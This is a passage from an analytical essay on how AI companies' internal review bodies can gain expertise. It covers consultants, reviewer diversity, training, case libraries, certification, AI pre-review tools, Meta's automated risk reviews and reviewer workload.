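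| Body shared between organisations | Slow to set up, and cases may queue | Split between members | Sees many companies' problems | Less tied to any one company |

If a permanent expert cost $400,000 a year and a consultant $8,000 a file (both figures are invented), the consultant would be cheaper as long as the body needed her for fewer than 50 files a year. But she sees a file only if the members realise they need her. If she would recognise 80% of the harms in her field, but members send her only half the files that contain one, she catches 40%. A permanent member who reads every file catches more, even if he recognises only 60% of those harms.

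When Gordon inspects other institutions for accrediting agencies, he asks how they would review an eye trial so specialised that no member could understand it. He hopes to hear that they would call a consultant. He says a board that meets once a month and sees ten protocols a year may not know whom to call. An AI company's review body may be closer to that board than to his own. The company's reviewers could sign contracts and confidentiality agreements with specialists before they need them. It would also help to have a written rule that refers any agent able to change live systems to the live-systems consultant, so that members don't have to notice the need themselves.

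Consultants to research ethics boards don't vote, which limits the damage a biased consultant can do but also lets members ignore inconvenient advice. An AI company could require its reviewers to respond in writing to a consultant's advice before they approve anything.

Gordon doesn't think boards need specialists for everything, because members can read up on a subject before the meeting. He describes ethical review as "not a closed book test". His own board set up a special process for emergency research on Ebola and during the pandemic, then realised that reviewing it was not fundamentally different from reviewing research in intensive care. This is a serious argument against recruiting an expert for every subject. A lawyer who has reviewed ten systems that handle personal data can probably review an eleventh, whatever is new about the software.

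The argument is weaker where members don't know what to look up. The Johns Hopkins board could have read about hexamethonium and lung damage, but nobody did. Gordon recommends caution, such as extra monitoring, until boards understand the risks of an unfamiliar technology. That may be the best a generalist can do, though he concedes that some precautions later prove unnecessary and hinder useful work.

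A review body shared by several AI companies could afford specialists that no single company could keep busy. Hosseini and colleagues cite annual budgets for US research ethics boards ranging from about $295,000 to $2.5 million, and one leading academic centre told them its board cost about $4.5 million in 2024. Three AI companies sharing a body that cost $4.5 million a year would each pay $1.5 million. But they would have to trust it with secrets they keep from one another, and its staff might hope for jobs at any of them. Kalkar and colleagues would let several specialist organisations work together on one evaluation, provided one of them remains accountable for the result. Without such a rule, each organisation could assume another had checked the live systems.

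### Three reviewers who miss different things

Three reviewers who each catch 40% of harms will together catch about 78% if their misses are unrelated, because all three will miss about 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). If they all miss the same harms, they will still catch only 40% together.

Most groups will fall somewhere in between. Suppose half of the harms come from the agent misbehaving and half from people misusing it or trusting it too much. Three alignment researchers each recognise 80% of the first half and none of the second, so each scores 40% overall. If their misses within the first half are unrelated, the three together catch nearly all of that half, which is only about 50% of the total. A fourth alignment researcher would add almost nothing.

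Suppose a specialist in how people behave around automation replaces one of them. She recognises 30% of the second half of the flaws and none of the first half, so she scores only 15% on her own, but the group now catches 63%. A company that chose reviewers by individual test scores would have turned her down. It should instead test candidates alongside the existing members and count the flaws that only the candidate finds.

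Variety also produces more false alarms. If each of three reviewers independently flags 10% of harmless files, 27% of those files will get at least one flag. Requiring at least two of the three to agree before the company acts would cut false alarms to about 3%. But if their misses are unrelated, it would also cut the detection rate from 78% to 35%, which is worse than any one of them would achieve alone. A majority vote loses most of the benefit of variety because a specialist is often the only reviewer who can see the problem.

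A better process would let any member's flag trigger a closer look by someone qualified, and members would vote only on how to respond to a harm that the check has confirmed. Members should also write down their concerns before they talk, as the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case did.

### A biosafety course in 22 countries

Hiring takes time, and a company may prefer to train the people it has. In *Measuring training effectiveness of laboratory biosafety program* (2023), Shrivastava, Stevens and colleagues followed up a five-day biosafety course at a training centre in Johannesburg. The centre ran the course 20 times between 2008 and 2014 for 402 people, mostly from African countries. The course covered 14 topics, including risk assessment, waste, sample transport and safety equipment.

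In 2015 the researchers sent participants a questionnaire about their own laboratories, and used the replies of 81 people from 22 countries. Most questions were yes-or-no, such as whether the laboratory had a safety policy or had assessed its hazards. Participants answered for the six months before the course and the six months after it, and positive answers rose from 50% to 84%.

The rise depended partly on whether the laboratory had a safety committee:

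| Safety committee | Respondents | Positive answers before | Positive answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formed after the course | 27 | 27% | 82% |
| Never had one | 9 | 30% | 63% |
| Already had one | 40 | 70% | 90% |

Laboratories that formed a committee started out much like those that never had one, but improved by 55 percentage points, compared with 33 for the others. A trained person may achieve more with a committee to put new ideas into practice. But nine respondents is a very small sample, and the managers who agreed to form a committee might have paid for improvements anyway. When participants named obstacles, 40 mentioned funding and 17 mentioned a lack of support or enforcement from management.

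The figures probably overstate the course's effect. Only a fifth of the participants are in the results, and those whose laboratories had improved may have been more likely to reply. Some had to remember what their laboratory was like seven years earlier. About 70% were laboratory managers, who were in effect grading their own laboratories. The researchers ran no significance tests and counted "not applicable" as a positive answer. They also had no comparison group, even though other programmes were pushing laboratories to improve in the same period. One of the roughly 20 questions asked whether there was a safety committee, so forming one automatically raised a laboratory's score, though only by about five points.

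A larger problem for the competence thesis is that the questionnaire didn't test whether anyone had become better at recognising danger. A laboratory could truthfully answer that it had assessed its hazards even if the assessment had missed the worst one. Shrivastava and colleagues cite a review of 22 studies that found strong evidence that safety training changes workers' behaviour, but insufficient evidence that it improves their health. Researchers have measured how well journal reviewers detect flaws in papers, and found that training brought a small gain that soon faded.

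### Cases, incidents and time in technical teams

Reviewers may learn more from practice than from lectures, but ordinary work provides little practice at recognising serious harm. If 2% of files are harmful, a member who reads 40 a year will see fewer than one harmful file on average, and if she misses one, she may never learn of it. With a library of past cases, she could review 50 in a few months. She would read each file as it stood before the decision, write down what she would ask, and then find out what happened.

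The library needs files without flaws too, or reviewers may just learn to refuse more often. Old cases can also teach them to look mainly for the kinds of flaws that caused past accidents. The company can test the library by giving it to a random half of its reviewers and then checking how well all of them find newly planted flaws, although one company would probably have too few reviewers to detect a small improvement.

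Reviews of the company's own incidents offer more recent material. The most useful exercise is to reread the file that the body approved and look for the fact that should have worried someone. If the file contained it, the members can practise recognising such facts. If it didn't, they can learn to ask for it, or the company can change what teams have to submit. Near misses are worth including because they are more common than disasters.

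Rotation gives a reviewer deeper knowledge. In the example, the privacy lawyer could spend three months with the engineers who run the company's databases and learn which records an agent with an ordinary employee's password could open. She would also learn whom to ask next time. However, the review body would lose three months of her work, and she might lose some of her independence, since she will have made friends on the team and may hope for a job there. The company could reduce this risk by keeping her off that team's cases for a year, but she would understand those cases best, so she could advise on them without voting.

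Rotation's effect on detection can be tested, as can the value of a case library. A simple test would be to count the planted flaws involving databases that the lawyer finds before and after the three months, and compare the change with that of a colleague who did not rotate.

### Certifying individuals

Certification could help a company that can't judge candidates itself. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a "Certified Evaluation Professional" credential, modelled on one for specialists in AI governance, with versions for particular sectors or regions. Evaluators would have to show they can design a test, interpret the results and recognise when the evidence doesn't support a conclusion. An accredited body would issue the certificates, and an outside organisation would need certified staff to keep its official status.

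No certification scheme for AI evaluators exists yet, so nobody can know whether certified evaluators would find more problems than others. That will depend on the examination. Asking candidates to review a mix of flawed and sound safety reports would come closer to measuring their ability to detect problems than asking them to define terms. A test of definitions would measure little more than a CV does, and academic rank did not predict good reviews at the emergency medicine journal.

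Certificates would also need frequent renewal. The privacy credential that Kalkar and colleagues mention requires renewal every two years. OpenAI went from no models at its Critical level to two in 19 months. A reviewer certified at the start could still have held a valid certificate at the end without knowing anything about the new danger. A short yearly test on recent incidents might be better than a long examination every two years.

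A compulsory certificate could also shrink an already small pool of experts and make it less varied. The specialist in human behaviour who scored 15% on her own would fail a general examination, even though her group needs her. Each certificate should therefore cover a particular kind of work, and a review body should be free to appoint some members without a certificate.

### Language models as extra reviewers

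A company can also give reviewers an AI tool that checks each file for problems. Hosseini and colleagues describe a study in which Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan gave ten research ethics cases to ChatGPT, Poe Assistant and Google Bard. The tools pointed out conflicts of interest and vulnerable participants, and suggested corrections. ADA Morning Huddle's *Streamlining research proposal review process with AI*, a summary for dentists, reports that the tools "effectively identified" such problems. But Hosseini and colleagues note that the study didn't evaluate the quality of the assessments, and that the tools' risk assessments were incomplete or inconsistent.

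Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh used models from OpenAI and Google to look for common errors in plans for animal experiments before human experts reviewed them. On average, at least 80% of the errors the models flagged were real. This figure, called precision, doesn't measure how many errors the models missed. If a tool flags 25 items in files containing 100 errors, and 20 of those items are real errors, its precision is 80% and its detection rate is 20%. The models had trouble comparing information in tables, such as how much pain an experiment would cause.

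In *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4 and GPT-4o could extract a study's aims, design and risks from Japanese research documents. Extracting stated risks is useful clerical work, but noticing risks the researcher left out is harder.

Much stronger models have since replaced all of these. GPT-6 Astra nearly always found the flaws planted in the stroke models, so a current model might well notice problems in a safety report that a tired committee would miss. The older studies are a poor guide to what AI can now detect, but their designs still show what a company should measure, including missed flaws and correct flags.

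In January 2026 Hosseini and colleagues called for guidelines on such tools in research oversight. They want humans to make every final decision, and they want rules that prevent an AI from counting towards a quorum. They also warn that researchers and reviewers may use models from the same company, which could make reviews too favourable. In the example, staff might use the new agent to draft its own safety report, and the review body might check the report with a closely related model. Both models could then miss the same problem.

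Hosseini and colleagues see a possible role for AI after people have finished their own review, finding issues they missed. The order could matter a great deal. Suppose that members detect 50% of harms on their own, the tool detects 60%, and their misses are unrelated. If members read the file first and the tool checks it afterwards, together they catch 80%. If members see the tool's report first and then find only a fifth of what it missed, the total is 68%. The second arrangement is quicker and still catches more than either the members or the tool alone, so a company that measured only the immediate result might be satisfied with it.

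Hosseini and colleagues also worry about deskilling, in which people who rely on AI lose the ability to do the work without it. If the members' own detection rate fell from 50% to 20% over several years, even a review in the better order would catch only 68%. If the tool improved over the same period, the decline could go unnoticed until a new kind of harm appeared that both the members and the tool missed.

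### Meta's automated risk review

Meta has tried automation on a much larger scale. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported from internal documents that the company would automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, people approved product changes before launch. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" that lists risks and requirements. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements.

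People still review some projects, for example when the risks are new or a team wants more feedback, but the documents leave that choice to the team. A product developer therefore has to recognise when a risk is unfamiliar, which takes much of the skill that the reviewers had. *Does Meta Care About User Safety*, by the privacy campaign group EPIC, argues that such assessments need expertise in several disciplines. It lists legal, ethical, privacy and security risks, and few product managers will know all four subjects.

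Product teams also have a reason not to look very hard for risks, because they are judged partly on how quickly they launch, according to Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022. He told Allyn and Bond that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Meta replied that it automates only low-risk decisions, has people review novel and complex issues, and audits the automated decisions. However, according to the documents, it was considering automating decisions about AI safety and risks to young people.

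In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk team as it automated manual reviews, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Five months later, *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, by Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products (Protti, 2026), described tools that fill in documents, find the relevant legal requirements and catch problems during development. Protti wrote that the tools strengthen experts' decisions, which could be true of the experts who remain even if Meta now has fewer of them.

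*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) reports that Meta's similar system for computer code reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put over 331,000 into use. Engineers later reversed the changes it put into use a third as often as others, and those changes led to serious incidents a fiftieth as often. But the system accepts only changes that it rates as low-risk, which should cause fewer incidents no matter who reviews them. A fair comparison would send a random share of the low-risk changes to human reviewers.

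Content moderation is another parallel. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta says its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations, while its staff describe "skeleton teams" and systems that misunderstand nuance, especially outside English. Both accounts could be accurate if the systems do better on common cases and worse on unusual ones, which in risk review may include the most harmful cases.

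Automation also changes what reviewers learn. If a reviewer used to read 200 files a year and a tool now clears 90% of them, she reads 20. An expert may learn more from 20 hard files than from 200 dull ones, but a beginner needs ordinary files to learn what normal looks like. A company could send reviewers a random tenth of the files that the tool has cleared, without saying which ones those are. That would give this reviewer 18 more files a year, and any problems she found in them would help show what the tool misses.

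### Enough time to read

Some automation may be unavoidable, because AI also produces more for people to review. Nagappan reports that code changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, while the share that got a timely review fell. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, told Allyn and Bond that companies wanting both speed and quality will have to use more AI, since people can do only so much in a given time, but that people still need to check the systems.

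If the five members in the example each give the review body four hours a week, it has about 1,000 hours a year, enough for 50 full reviews at 20 hours each. If submissions rise by 51%, the members must cut each review to about 13 hours or leave a third of the files unread. Even an expert on live systems won't notice that the agent's permissions are too broad without time to look at how it gets them.

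A 40-hour course for all five members takes 200 hours of reviewing time, enough for ten reviews. If the course raises d from 0.30 to 0.35 and those ten files go unreviewed, the body will recognise about 7% fewer harms that year than it would have without the course. If the benefit lasts, it will recognise about 17% more the next year. The company should pay for extra hours during the course or schedule it for a quiet month.

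The body can also save time without lowering d much. A single member can handle small updates to an agent it has already approved, and software can check that a file is complete. More members would help too, if they read files closely and don't just attend meetings. For the new agent, the body could approve the trial with 50 users, block changes to live systems for now, and spend most of its 20 hours on the records from the trial. The product executive may want all 2,000 staff to have the agent by Friday, so the other members need the right to postpone the decision until they have finished reading.
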